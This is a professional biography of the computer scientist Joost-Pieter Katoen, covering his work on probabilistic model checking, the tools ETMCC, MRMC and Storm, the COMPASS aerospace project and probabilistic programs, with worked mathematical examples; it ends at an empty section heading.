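# Joost-Pieter Katoen: a professional biography

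## From student in Twente to associate professor, 1987–2004

Joost-Pieter Katoen is a Dutch computer scientist who develops mathematical methods for proving that software, and systems with random behaviour, work correctly. He has held the chair of Software Modeling and Verification at RWTH Aachen University in Germany since December 2004 and has also been its Vice-Rector for Teaching and Learning since 2024, according to his entry at the Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences. He still works part-time at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where he trained. The university lists him for a course on probabilistic programming in 2026/2027.

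### Formal methods, model checking and Markov chains

Katoen's field is formal methods, which uses mathematical techniques to specify systems and prove properties of them. For example, a three-line program might replace $x$ by $x+y$, then $y$ by $x-y$, then $x$ by $x-y$. If it starts with $x=a$ and $y=b$, then $x$ is $a+b$ after the first line, $y$ is $a$ after the second, and $x$ is $b$ after the third, so the program has swapped the two values. This algebra proves that the program works for every pair of whole numbers, while a tester who tried a thousand pairs would have checked only those.

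In model checking, an algorithm does the proof. The engineer supplies a property and a model of the system's possible states and the steps between them, and the algorithm checks exhaustively whether the model satisfies the property. At a crossing with one light for cars and one for pedestrians, each either red or green, the model has at most four states, and the property is that the two lights are never green together. The algorithm starts with both lights red, follows every switch the controller allows and inspects each state it reaches. If it finds both lights green, it can return the sequence of switches that led there, so the engineer knows what to repair. Real systems can have millions of states, and much of the research in the field is about handling that many.

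Probabilistic model checking is model checking for systems that, unlike those in the two examples, behave randomly. The answer is often a probability or an expected value. The main model in Katoen's early work is the continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), which moves between states after random, exponentially distributed waiting times. Each possible step has a rate $\lambda$. If it is the only step out of a state, the chance that it has happened by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average wait is $1/\lambda$. If there are several, the chain takes the one with the shortest wait. The chain is memoryless, meaning that the time it has already spent in a state does not change the odds of what comes next.

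*A tool for model-checking Markov chains* (Hermanns, Katoen and colleagues, 2002) uses the Hubble space telescope as an example. The telescope steers with six gyroscopes and needs three of them for full accuracy. The four researchers assume that each gyroscope lasts ten years on average, though they concede this may not be realistic. Each then fails at rate 1/10 per year, so the state "six working" has a total exit rate of 6/10 and lasts about 20 months on average. Once only two work, the telescope goes into sleep mode. This step takes 1/100 of a year on average, so its rate is 100. Another gyroscope fails at rate 2/10, so the probability that the telescope enters sleep mode first is 100/100.2, or 0.998. A shuttle mission can then restore all six gyroscopes, but if none are left working, the telescope crashes.

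### Eindhoven, Philips and the thesis

Katoen took his master's degree in computer science at Twente in 1987. According to Academia Europaea's *Joost-Pieter Katoen*, he became a researcher at the Technical University of Eindhoven in February 1988. He spent two years there with Martin Rem, one of four people who took their PhD with Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch pioneer of programming theory. Dijkstra taught that a programmer should develop a program together with the argument for its correctness, instead of writing it first and looking for errors afterwards. Katoen later called this an eye-opener in *On Research with Joost-Pieter Katoen* (Kaminski, 2023). He was less taken with weakest-precondition reasoning, which works backwards through a program from a desired result to what must hold at the start. He found it "pretty abstract" and never expected to work on it himself.

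Katoen earned a professional doctorate in engineering in Eindhoven in 1990, a Dutch qualification that follows a master's degree and is separate from the PhD. From January 1990 he worked as a research scientist at the Philips Research Laboratories in the same city. He returned to Twente in April 1992.

He received his doctorate there on 18 April 1996 with the thesis *Quantitative and Qualitative Extensions of Event Structures* (1996), supervised by Chris Vissers and Ed Brinksma. University of Twente's *FMT congratulates Prof. Joost-Pieter Katoen on his 60th birthday* (2024) mentions only Brinksma. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Hendrik Ed Brinksma* records that Brinksma had been a doctoral student of Vissers.

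An event structure describes behaviour as a set of events with relations between them. In the standard form, causality fixes which events must come before a given event, and conflict marks pairs of events that cannot both occur in one run. Suppose a computer sends a message, which the network either delivers or loses. Sending is a cause of each outcome, and the two outcomes are in conflict. If a clock on another machine ticks independently of the message, the event structure leaves the tick unordered relative to the message events. Many other models describe a run as a single sequence, so they need one run with the tick before the delivery and another with the tick after it. Researchers call the approach without these artificial orderings "true" concurrency, and they use it to give a precise meaning to process algebras, small formal languages for building a description of a concurrent system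 out of its parts.

Katoen studied event structures extended with time and probability. In the example, such an extension could give delivery a probability of 0.99 and loss a probability of 0.01, and require that delivery come at least two milliseconds after sending. Time and probability have stayed in his work ever since, but event structures have been far less prominent because of what happened next in Germany.

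### Erlangen and a meeting in Birmingham

In January 1997 Katoen became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg with Ulrich Herzog, an expert on performance analysis and queueing theory. Researchers in that field routinely use continuous-time Markov chains (CTMCs) to estimate how long a queue grows or how often a component fails. Herzog let him choose his own direction, telling him to "do something new", and Katoen told Kaminski that this was how he got into model checking.

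Stochastic process algebras already let people assemble a large continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) from small components, but nobody had a good way to verify the result. According to *Orna Kupferman's Interview with Christel Baier, Holger Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen* (2022), the first ideas for model checking CTMCs arose in Birmingham, at a meeting of a joint project of German and British research groups on stochastic systems and process algebra. Katoen and Christel Baier, a German computer scientist, were both there. The ideas mainly concerned how to check whether a system reaches some state before a deadline. Back in Germany, Holger Hermanns suggested adding an operator for the steady state, the long-run share of time that a system spends in given states. The three then developed a data structure to support the whole logic. They answered Kupferman's questions jointly, so the interview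 doesn't show which of the Birmingham ideas came from Baier and which from Katoen.

Baier took her doctorate in Mannheim and held posts there and in Bonn. She has been a full professor at TU Dresden since 2006 and is now dean of its computer science faculty, according to *Principles of Formal Quantitative Analysis*, the volume for her 60th birthday. Katoen's chapter in it is titled "The Optimal Strategy to Meet the Deadline: Ask Christel!" He and Baier have written more than 20 papers together since 1998, according to TU Dresden's *Prof. Christel Baier awarded Honorary Doctorate by RWTH Aachen University* (2022). They also wrote a textbook on model checking. Hermanns was Katoen's colleague at Twente around 2000 and now works at Saarland University in Saarbrücken.

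### Reaching a target before a deadline

Baier, Katoen and Hermanns published their first joint result in *Approximate Symbolic Model Checking of Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (1999). Until then, nearly everyone in the field had worked with models that move in discrete steps, and had asked for the probability that a system *ever* reaches a target. That question is nearly useless for the telescope, because it eventually crashes with probability 1. Shuttles could in principle keep repairing failed gyroscopes forever, but the probability of that is 0. An operator would rather know whether the chance of a crash within the next ten years is below 1%.

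Without a deadline, the probability of ever reaching the target can be found by solving a system of linear equations. Each state has one unknown, the probability of reaching the target from there, which equals the weighted average of the unknowns of the states that can come next. With a deadline $d$, this system is no longer enough, because the probability also depends on the time remaining, which is a real number.

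The way out was to split the deadline. The system stays in its current state $s$ for some time $x$ and then jumps to a successor $s'$, from which it has $d-x$ left to reach the target. Write $R(s,s')$ for the rate of the jump and $E(s)$ for the sum of all rates out of $s$. The probability density of jumping to $s'$ at exactly time $x$ is $R(s,s')\,e^{-E(s)x}$. Multiply this by the probability of making it from $s'$ in the remaining time, add up over all successors, and integrate over every possible $x$:

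$$p(s,d)=\int_0^d \sum_{s'} R(s,s')\,e^{-E(s)x}\;p(s',d-x)\,dx$$

For a target state, $p$ is 1. The integral equation is of Volterra type, with the unknown function $p$ on both sides and the variable $d$ as the upper limit of the integral.

A machine with three states illustrates the equation. It starts out good, degrades at rate 1, and once degraded fails at rate 2. What is the probability that it fails within one time unit?

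Work from the end. A degraded machine with time $t$ left fails in time with probability $1-e^{-2t}$. A good machine has to degrade at some moment $x$ between 0 and 1, which has density $e^{-x}$, and then fail in the remaining $1-x$. So the answer is

$$\int_0^1 e^{-x}\left(1-e^{-2(1-x)}\right)dx=\left(1-e^{-1}\right)^2\approx 0.40$$

We can check this number by considering two parts that break independently, each at rate 1. The first breakage comes at rate 2 and the second at rate 1. These are the machine's two waits in the opposite order, which doesn't change their sum. Each part has broken by time 1 with probability $1-e^{-1}$, so both have broken by then with probability $(1-e^{-1})^2$.

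Substitution works here because the machine only gets worse. If a mechanic can return it from degraded to good, the probabilities for those two states depend on each other. One then starts with $p=0$ for every state except the target, puts these values into the right-hand side to get a better estimate, and repeats. The estimates converge to the true probabilities.

Users also need a language for asking such questions. Aziz and colleagues had already devised a logic for properties of CTMCs, and Baier, Katoen and Hermanns extended it with the steady-state operator. In the resulting logic, CSL, users can state that the machine fails within one time unit with probability at most 0.5, which is true, or at most 0.3, which is false. They can also state that a server is down at most 2% of the time in the long run. Formulas can contain other formulas, so users can ask how often, in the long run, a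 system is in a state from which failure within an hour is likely.

The word "symbolic" in the 1999 title refers to the data structure. A binary decision diagram stores a yes-or-no function compactly, as a graph in which repeated parts occur only once. Baier and her co-authors proposed to carry out the integration on a variety that ends in numbers, so that it can hold rates and probabilities. They told Kupferman that theirs was one of the first papers, and perhaps the first, to use such diagrams for random processes in real time.

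### ETMCC and the return to Twente

Katoen returned to Twente in April 1999 as associate professor in the Formal Methods and Tools group. He and Hermanns put the theory into practice in ETMCC, the Erlangen–Twente Markov Chain Checker, which they developed with Joachim Meyer-Kayser and Markus Siegle, who both worked in Erlangen. In *A Markov Chain Model Checker*, presented at the TACAS conference in 2000, the four described it as, to their knowledge, the first model checker for CTMCs. The program was small by industrial standards, with about 8,000 lines of Java for the kernel and 1,500 for the user interface, and took some eight person-months to develop.

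This first version solved the integral equation by numerical integration, which divides the time up to the deadline into short intervals. The textbook formulas were inaccurate because they gave too much weight to the earliest intervals, so the team switched to a piecewise scheme. This fixed the inaccuracy, but the method remained slow because doubling the number of intervals roughly quadrupled the running time.

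By 2002 ETMCC also offered uniformization, which performance analysts already knew and which became the prevailing method. Every transition that leaves the target is first deleted, so a system that reaches the target stays there. Having reached the target *by* time $t$ is then the same as being there *at* time $t$, so the tool can compute the probability that the CTMC is in the target at that moment without solving the integral equation.

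Uniformization answers that by running all states on one clock. Choose a rate at least as high as the fastest exit rate in the chain, which for the three-state machine is 2, and let ticks arrive at random at that rate. The degraded machine, whose exit rate is 2, fails at the next tick. The good machine has an exit rate of only 1, so at each tick it degrades with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays as it is. The number of ticks in one time unit follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and the rest is multiplication:

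| Ticks in one time unit | Probability of that many ticks | Probability that the machine has failed by then | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 0.4060 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2707 | 0.5 | 0.1353 |
| 3 | 0.1804 | 0.75 | 0.1353 |
| 4 | 0.0902 | 0.875 | 0.0789 |
| 5 | 0.0361 | 0.9375 | 0.0338 |
| 6 | 0.0120 | 0.9688 | 0.0117 |
| 7 or more | 0.0045 | nearly 1 | 0.0045 |

The products add up to 0.40, as before. Large numbers of ticks hardly matter, and a program can work out in advance where to stop for any accuracy the user wants. This is much harder with numerical integration, if it is possible at all.

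Hermanns and his co-authors ran both methods on a 300 MHz workstation, and uniformization was hundreds of times faster than numerical integration in two tests. The first modelled a pair of queues in series, with 861 states, and computed the probability that both fill up within two time units. Integration took 448 seconds even with a coarse division into 64 intervals, while uniformization took 0.45. The second modelled a server that visits ten stations in turn, with 15,360 states, and the times were 7,090 seconds and 12. ETMCC also stored a chain as a sparse matrix, which records only the nonzero rates, instead of using decision diagrams. Within three years the team had moved away from both techniques that the 1999 paper proposed for the computation, decision diagrams and numerical integration, but the characterization of the deadline problem remained valid.

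Baier, Hermanns and Katoen brought the theory and the algorithms together in "Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains", which they wrote with Boudewijn Haverkort, a specialist in performance evaluation. It appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in June 2003 and is among the journal's 100 most cited papers, according to Saarland University's *Passed the test of time*.

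Both papers won prizes about two decades later. The 1999 paper received the Test-of-Time Award of CONCUR, the main conference on concurrency theory, at its 2022 meeting in Warsaw. The jury selected it as one of two papers from 1998 to 2001, according to RWTH Aachen University's *CONCUR Test-of-Time Award*. In the opening question of the interview, Kupferman mistakenly places the paper at CONCUR 1998. It is in the proceedings of the tenth conference, in 1999, and the three authors give that year in their reply.

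The 2003 paper won the Jean-Claude Laprie Award, for work with a lasting influence on dependable computing. The awarding body, IFIP Working Group 10.4, gives the award year as 2023 in the headline of *Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns, and Katoen Win the 2023 Jean-Claude Laprie Award* (2023) but as 2022 in the text. TU Dresden's *Jean-Claude Laprie Award for Christine Baier* (2023) also gives 2022. Both pages describe the same award, and the ceremony was in Porto on 27 June 2023.

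The working group credits the paper with providing a theoretical foundation for several later tools, including PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, and Storm, which Katoen's group built in Aachen. It also reports that the European Space Agency has used the approach to evaluate the dependability of space systems, and BMW to evaluate designs for autonomous driving. Prize citations tend to be generous, and this one includes no figures for what the agency or the carmaker gained. The influence on tools is better supported, since a program that checks CSL formulas on a CTMC needs algorithms of this sort.

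Katoen's duties at Twente grew in the same years. According to a curriculum vitae at Academia Europaea, he chaired the examination board from 2000 to 2004 and the Formal Methods and Tools group from 2002 to 2004. He also returned to Birmingham for several research stays as a visiting professor between 2000 and 2003. In 2004 the University of Freiburg offered him a full professorship in software engineering, but he went to Aachen instead that December and continued to work at Twente one day a week.

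## The chair in Aachen from 2004: textbook, aerospace projects and Storm

In Aachen Katoen succeeded Klaus Indermark, who had founded the chair in December 1975 for programming languages and program analysis. Academia Europaea dates Katoen's professorship from December 2004. RWTH Aachen University's *Lehrstuhl für Softwaremodellierung und Verifikation (Informatik 2)*, the directory entry for the chair, gives 1 October 2005 as the date he took it over. Both dates are probably right, in which case he would have been a professor in Aachen for ten months before Indermark retired. The department held its farewell colloquium for Indermark on 4 November 2005, and Katoen gave a lecture there on verifying stochastic systems. Noll (2024), *33 Years at i2 and Beyond*, a talk by a long-standing member of the chair, reproduces the invitation.

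The chair's group is now called Software Modeling and Verification, or MOVES. It applies formal methods to systems including safety-critical systems, robots and distributed systems, and much of its work is on tools that automate the proofs. According to RWTH Aachen University, the group has verified C code for key car components with a large manufacturer and has built Attestor, a tool for Java programs that rearrange linked data in memory. Its best-known tools concern probability. By about 2013, Katoen had brought in 18 projects worth some 5.2 million euros since his appointment, according to his curriculum vitae at Academia Europaea.

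### One day a week in Twente

Katoen was at first still an associate professor in his 20% post at Twente. In January 2009 he became a part-time professor there, with the same hours. He still holds the post. In March 2026 a prize jury of the KHMW, the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities, listed him as professor of formal methods at Twente. The Leopoldina simplifies this history to "since 1999 Professor", almost ten years before he gained that title at Twente.

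The double post also let the two universities share doctoral students. Tingting Han defended her thesis on probabilistic systems at both in 2009. Martin Neuhäußer defended his in January 2010, first in Twente and three days later in Aachen, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Old News*. The university's annual report *Software Modeling and Verification* lists both as Aachen staff, but the Dutch research council NWO funded them. Katoen also supervised Marijn Jongerden's thesis on the energy use of battery-powered systems together with Boudewijn Haverkort, his co-author on the 2003 paper, who was then at Twente.

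Katoen's first doctoral student, Dino Distefano, won the Roger Needham Award in 2012 for research on software verification, as RWTH Aachen University reported at the time. Twelve people had completed doctorates with Katoen by about 2013.

### *Principles of Model Checking*

In 2008 MIT Press published *Principles of Model Checking*, which Katoen wrote with Christel Baier. It has ten chapters and just under a thousand pages. The opening chapters show how to turn a concurrent program or a circuit into a transition system, the graph of states and steps that a model checker explores.

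The next ones deal with properties of single runs, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and with linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for writing them down. To check an LTL property, the algorithm translates its negation into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property, combines this automaton with the transition system, and searches for a run that both allow. If there is none, the property holds.

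The sixth chapter introduces computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express what *could* happen from a given state, for example that the system can get back to its starting state from every reachable state. No LTL formula expresses this property, because a system may have it without ever going back.

Two chapters then explain how to make the state space smaller, one by merging states that behave alike and the other by skipping redundant orderings. If two steps don't affect each other, the algorithm need not try both orders. Katoen's event structures avoided the same redundancy. The last two chapters add clocks and probabilities.

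The KHMW jury writes that hundreds of universities use the book and that it has thousands of citations, but gives no source for the number of universities. The Leopoldina describes the book as a standard reference.

### COMPASS: checking a spacecraft design

In November 2007 the group announced that it would lead a two-year international project with 500,000 euros from the European Space Agency (ESA). The project produced COMPASS, a set of tools for checking spacecraft designs, which engineers had mostly validated by manual analysis, review and inspection. In *Towards trustworthy aerospace systems*, Katoen (2013) lists the partners as the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, the satellite builder Thales Alenia Space, and Ellidiss, which developed the user interface. ESA also supervised the work.

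Engineers describe the spacecraft in SLIM, an extended form of the design language AADL. As COMPASS's *Correctness, Modeling and Performance of Aerospace Systems* explains, a SLIM model covers the hardware, the software and the connections between them, and separate error models describe the faults. Take an on-board computer with a main battery and a spare. The ordinary model says that the computer switches to the spare when the voltage drops. The error model says that each battery fails at a certain rate and then delivers no voltage. The tools can combine the two and answer several kinds of question:

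- Does the computer always switch over when it should?
- Which combinations of faults leave it without power?
- How likely is a loss of power within ten years?

The last of these is the deadline problem for CTMCs that Katoen worked on in Erlangen and Twente. COMPASS provides templates for common requirements, so engineers fill in the details and don't have to write the logical formulas themselves.

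The main published test was on a new ESA satellite. *Formal correctness, safety, dependability, and performance analysis of a satellite* (2012), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in Zurich, describes how the researchers modelled the satellite platform while its developers were still designing it by conventional means. The model had nearly 50 million discrete states, and the tools automatically generated fault trees with 66 nodes from it. A fault tree breaks a system failure down into the component faults that can cause it, and engineers typically draw it by hand.

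The project found many inconsistencies in the early design documents. This is good evidence that formal modelling can find problems early, when they are cheap to fix, but weaker evidence that the usual reviews would have missed them, because reviewers would have had many more chances to find them. The model was also about as large as the algorithms could handle.

ESA continued to support the work. In December 2012 the group was hiring for a project to improve COMPASS for the next generation of European rockets. Anzen Engineering later received an ESA incubator grant to develop version 3.0 further, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Moves News*. In his curriculum vitae of about 2013, Katoen calls COMPASS the largest industrial project to use probabilistic verification, but the group now describes it on its website as "one of the largest".

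### From MRMC to Storm

COMPASS did its probabilistic calculations with MRMC, the Markov Reward Model Checker, which Katoen's group released in 2005 as the successor to ETMCC. A "reward" is a number attached to a state or step, such as the energy used there, so MRMC could also compute quantities such as expected energy use. Like the finished ETMCC, it stored models explicitly, state by state.

Around 2012 the group started over with a new program, Storm. Dehnert, Junges, Katoen and Volk write in *A STORM is Coming* (2017) that they wanted a platform for trying out new algorithms and kinds of model, and that most existing open-source tools were not flexible enough. They released Storm as open source that year. It has more than 170,000 lines of C++, about 18 times as many as the first ETMCC had lines of code.

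At its release, Storm lacked several features of PRISM, including the ability to weigh several objectives against each other and to check LTL properties. It could handle multiple objectives by 2020, when *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) described the tool in full. It could check LTL properties by the 2023 tool competition.

Storm takes a model and a property as input. The user can write the model in PRISM's language or in JANI, a format that several tools share, or supply a fault tree, a Petri net or a probabilistic program. Storm works out the states and transitions, sets up equations for the quantity in question and solves them. It returns yes, no or a number, and on request it can also return the choices that achieve that number.

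Those choices arise in Markov decision processes (MDPs), which combine random outcomes with choices made by a controller or an environment. The tool computes a maximum or minimum over all strategies to find the best result a controller can achieve or the worst result a hostile environment can cause.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the children's board game First Orchard as its example. In the paper's simplified version, two apples and two cherries are on the trees, and a raven is two steps away. The players throw a die with four equally likely faces. "Apple" and "cherry" let them pick that fruit if any is left, "basket" lets them pick whichever they like, and "raven" moves the raven one step closer. The players win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives.

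Write $V(a,c,r)$ for the best possible chance of winning with $a$ apples and $c$ cherries left and the raven $r$ steps away. It is 1 once all the fruit has gone and 0 if the raven arrives first. While both trees still have fruit,

$$V(a,c,r)=\tfrac14\Big[V(a{-}1,c,r)+V(a,c{-}1,r)+\max\{V(a{-}1,c,r),\,V(a,c{-}1,r)\}+V(a,c,r{-}1)\Big]$$

The maximum is there because the players choose when they throw "basket". If one tree is empty, the face for that fruit wastes a throw. With one apple left and the raven one step away, two faces win, one loses and one changes nothing, so $V=\frac14(1+1+0+V)$, which gives $V=2/3$. The other values follow one by one:

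| Fruit left on the two trees | Raven one step away | Raven two steps away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 2 and 0 | 4/9 | 20/27 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 19/24 |
| 2 and 1 | 13/36 | 145/216 |
| 2 and 2 | 13/48 | 329/576 |

The players start in the bottom right-hand corner, where their chance of winning is about 0.571, which is the number Storm returns. Suppose they have two apples and one cherry left to pick, the raven is two steps away, and they throw "basket". They should take an apple, which leaves one fruit on each tree and a 19/24 (0.79) chance of winning. Taking the last cherry leaves a lower chance, 20/27 (0.74), because every later throw of "cherry" would be wasted.

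Storm's model of this small game has 90 states, partly because it treats throwing the die and acting on the result as separate steps. The full game, with four kinds of fruit and four pieces of each, has about 22,500 states, and the best strategy wins with probability 0.631.

For large models, Storm usually starts from rough values and improves them repeatedly, as in the calculation for CTMCs. Many tools stopped once the values barely changed, but values can change slowly while still far from the right answer. Storm therefore also offers methods that narrow an upper and a lower bound on the answer, and exact arithmetic with fractions, which takes more computation. When Hensel and colleagues ran 96 test problems, the default method solved 73 and gave four wrong answers, while the exact method gave no wrong answers but solved only 43.

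### Storm in the tool competitions

The KHMW jury claims that Storm has been "consistently outperforming competitors in international competitions". The competition is QComp, which compares tools for probabilistic and timed models and was held in 2019, 2020 and 2023.

QComp has never had an official winner. Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues write in *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, their report on the first edition, that they cared less about a ranking than about getting the field to agree on common formats and tests. Developers of the competing tools, including Storm's, helped write the reports.

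Nine tools took part in 2019, with 100 test problems. Storm could handle 96 of them, compared with 86 for mcsta, 63 for EPMC and 58 for PRISM. In the speed tests that Hensel and colleagues summarize, Storm did best with default settings on the 43 problems that all four tools supported, but PRISM was very close. Storm was clearly ahead when the developers could choose settings for each problem. With default settings, it was the fastest of all nine tools on a third of the problems it supported, and with tailored settings on half.

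The 2020 edition used the same problems but grouped the tests into tracks by how accurate the answers had to be. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues report in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* that Storm was the only one of nine tools to enter every track. It was also the only entrant in the strictest track, which required exact answers.

Storm's best results came in 2023, when the organisers posed harder kinds of question. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports how long three tools took to compute long-run averages in 20 MDPs. Storm was the fastest on 19, and PET beat it by 0.3 seconds on the other. On one model with about 105,000 states, Storm took 4.8 seconds, MultiGain 190 and PET about 4,500. Storm was also faster than PRISM and EPMC on 46 queries with several objectives, but the tools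 gave different answers on 12 of these, and the organisers didn't establish which were right.

The jury's claim is too strong. Storm has covered more kinds of problem than its rivals and has often been the fastest, and in 2023 it dominated the two speed comparisons just described. But "consistently" is inaccurate for 2019, and Andriushchenko and colleagues recall that in the first two editions some specialised tools did much better than any other participant on the tasks they specialised in.

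### Sebastian Junges and unknown probabilities

The results of even a fast and exact tool depend on the probabilities it is given. In the full Orchard game, each face of the die has probability 1/6. When Volk and colleagues let these probabilities vary between 5/36 and 7/36, the best winning chance ranged from 0.43 with the least favourable dice to 0.80 with the most favourable. They note that this variation in the dice matters much more than how well the players choose.

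Engineers often have only estimates of how likely a component is to fail, and sometimes they can choose a probability themselves. Parameter synthesis finds the values of these probabilities for which a property holds. Sebastian Junges, one of Katoen's main collaborators on it, took his doctorate in Aachen, helped develop Storm from its early years, and worked at the University of California, Berkeley, around 2020. He is now at Radboud University in Nijmegen and still publishes with Katoen, most recently the 2026 Storm tutorial.

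The small version of the game is enough to show the idea. Suppose one apple is left and the raven is one step away, but the die is loaded: "raven" has an unknown probability $p$ and the other three faces share the rest equally. The chance of winning is then

$$V(p)=\frac{2(1-p)}{2+p}$$

For a fair die, $p=1/4$ and $V=2/3$, as before. For the players to have a chance of at least 0.8, $p$ must be at most $1/7$.

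With larger models and more parameters, such formulas can become enormous. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), which Junges and Katoen wrote with Tim Quatmann and others, avoids the formula by a method called parameter lifting. The user picks a range for each parameter, say $p$ between 0.10 and 0.14. The method then gives every state its own copy of $p$, which can take any value in the range independently of the others. This makes the worst case easy to compute, because each state can take whichever end of its range is worse.

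If the property holds in that worst case, it holds for every value in the range. If it doesn't, this may only be because the copies took different values, which a single $p$ cannot do. One can then split the range into smaller pieces and check each piece again. For a Markov chain, choosing the copies' values turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, so a tool like Storm can solve it with its existing algorithms. For an MDP, the problem becomes a two-player game.

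The method handled models with millions of states and thousands of transitions with unknown probabilities, and it quickly classified at least 95% of the possible parameter values. One use is to find the highest component failure probability at which a system still meets its requirements. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys the progress over the preceding decade.

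Junges and Katoen also worked on an early method for safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions cost least, but some of the trials may be dangerous. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), presented at the TACAS conference in 2016, considers MDPs whose costs are unknown until the program explores them. The method first computes a permissive strategy, which may allow several actions in each state but is safe however the program chooses among them. The program then learns using only the actions that this strategy allows.

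Actions have to be checked in combination because their risks accumulate. Suppose a robot has to cross two rooms with at most a 5% risk of crashing, and each room has a shortcut with a 3% risk and a slower route with none. Either shortcut is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of 5.9%, so a permissive strategy can't allow both. The excluded shortcut might be part of the lowest-cost safe route, so the method repeats the process with other permissive strategies. The researchers proved that the final strategy is safe and has the lowest cost the safety requirement allows, and tested the method with a prototype.

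Researchers now often call a component that blocks unsafe actions in this way a shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), whose accompanying software Junges co-authored, cites the 2016 paper.

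## Probabilistic programs and the FRAPPANT grant, 2009–2026

In the years between MRMC and Storm, Katoen took up a second subject, probabilistic programs. He told Kaminski that his interest began with a book by the computer scientists Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, who apply weakest-precondition reasoning to programs that make random choices. He had found this kind of reasoning very abstract in Eindhoven. Now he was attracted by the step from finite Markov models to programs, since a few lines of code can describe a system with infinitely many states. He visited McIver and Morgan in 2009, co-supervised a doctoral student and wrote several papers with them.

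He wanted to know how much of the reasoning a computer could do. In 2010 he, McIver, Morgan and Larissa Meinicke published a first method for generating loop invariants. But he felt he still didn't fully grasp what the calculus was computing, so his group put a good deal of work into an operational reading, which explains a program by what happens when it runs. On this reading the program is a Markov decision process (MDP). Each state records the values of the variables and the part of the program still to run, and a run that stops collects a reward. The calculus gives the expected reward, a quantity Katoen's model checkers already computed for finite MDPs.

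Katoen had mostly published at meetings on concurrency and verification. With his work on probabilistic programs, he also began to submit to POPL and OOPSLA, two of the main conferences on programming languages.

### Expected values, calculated backwards

A probabilistic program is a program that can draw random values. In many languages it can also condition on observed data, ruling out runs that contradict an observation. If a program flips two fair coins, both land heads with probability 1/4. If it then observes that at least one coin landed heads, the run with two tails is ruled out and the probability rises to 1/3. Such programs describe randomised algorithms, security protocols and the statistical models of machine learning. They are usually short but hard to understand.

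Where Dijkstra's calculus works backwards from a condition, McIver and Morgan's version starts from a quantity $f$, such as the final value of a variable, and works backwards to its expected value. Write $\mathrm{wp}(P,f)$ for the expected value of $f$ after running the program $P$. For an assignment, one replaces the variable in $f$ by its new value. For two programs in a row, one deals with the second first and feeds the result into the first. For a program that runs $P$ with probability $p$ and $Q$ otherwise, the rule is

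$$\mathrm{wp}(\{P\}\,[p]\,\{Q\},\,f)=p\cdot \mathrm{wp}(P,f)+(1-p)\cdot \mathrm{wp}(Q,f)$$

*Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that adds 5 to $b$ with probability 4/5 and otherwise sets $b$ to 10. The expected final value of $b$ is $\frac45(b+5)+\frac15\cdot 10=\frac45 b+6$. If $b$ starts at 10, it ends at 14 on average. The formula holds for every starting value, whereas each run of a simulation starts from a specific one.

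### One loop and its invariant

Loops are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many passes to work back through. Take this one, also from Hark and colleagues but with different names for the variables:

> while $c=1$: with probability 1/2 set $c$ to 0, otherwise add 1 to $n$

If $c=1$ at the start, the loop adds 0 to $n$ with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. The average increase is 1, so the expected final value is $n+1$.

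A loop invariant gives the same number without summing an infinite series. Let $I$ be $n+1$ if $c=1$ and $n$ otherwise. Before a pass, $c$ is 1, so $I$ is $n+1$. Half the time, the pass sets $c$ to 0 and $I$ becomes $n$. The other half, it raises $n$ by 1 and leaves $c$ unchanged, so $I$ becomes $n+2$, where $n$ is still the value before the pass. The average of $n$ and $n+2$ is $n+1$, so a pass preserves $I$ on average, which makes $I$ a loop invariant. When the loop stops, $I$ equals the final value of $n$.

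The expected final $n$ equals the starting value of $I$, but the calculation so far proves only that it is *at most* that value. The general rule, Park induction, gives only upper bounds.

Hark and colleagues show how the same test can give a wrong result by adding a counter $k$ to the loop that goes up by 1 in every pass. The quantity "$n$, plus $1+2^k$ if $c=1$" then passes the test, but with $k=0$ at the start it equals $n+2$, which is too high. The loop is still running after $k$ passes with probability $1/2^k$, so the $2^k$ term always contributes exactly 1 to the average, even though the loop stops with probability 1 and the term then disappears.

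Hark, Kaminski, Jürgen Giesl and Katoen worked out side conditions that exclude such cases. In the version that fits this loop, the expected number of passes must be finite, $I$ must equal $n$ once the loop has stopped, and the expected size of the change in $I$ during one pass must stay below some fixed limit. The loop makes two passes on average and $I$ always changes by exactly 1, so $n+1$ is also a lower bound and therefore exact. For the false candidate the change is $1+2^k$, which grows without limit as $k$ increases. The conditions come from the optional stopping theorem in probability theory, which is about when a gambler cannot beat a fair game by choosing a time to quit.

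Checking an invariant takes one pass through the loop, but finding one is hard. Even knowing the right answer may not help, because an invariant has to work for every state, including those in which the loop has already stopped. For the loop above, $n+1$ is right while the loop is still running but wrong once it has stopped, so it fails the check. A pass leaves the value at $n+1$ half the time and raises it to $n+2$ the other half, which increases the average by 1/2. For other loops, an invariant may also have to contain exponentials or infinite sums.

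### Run-times and termination

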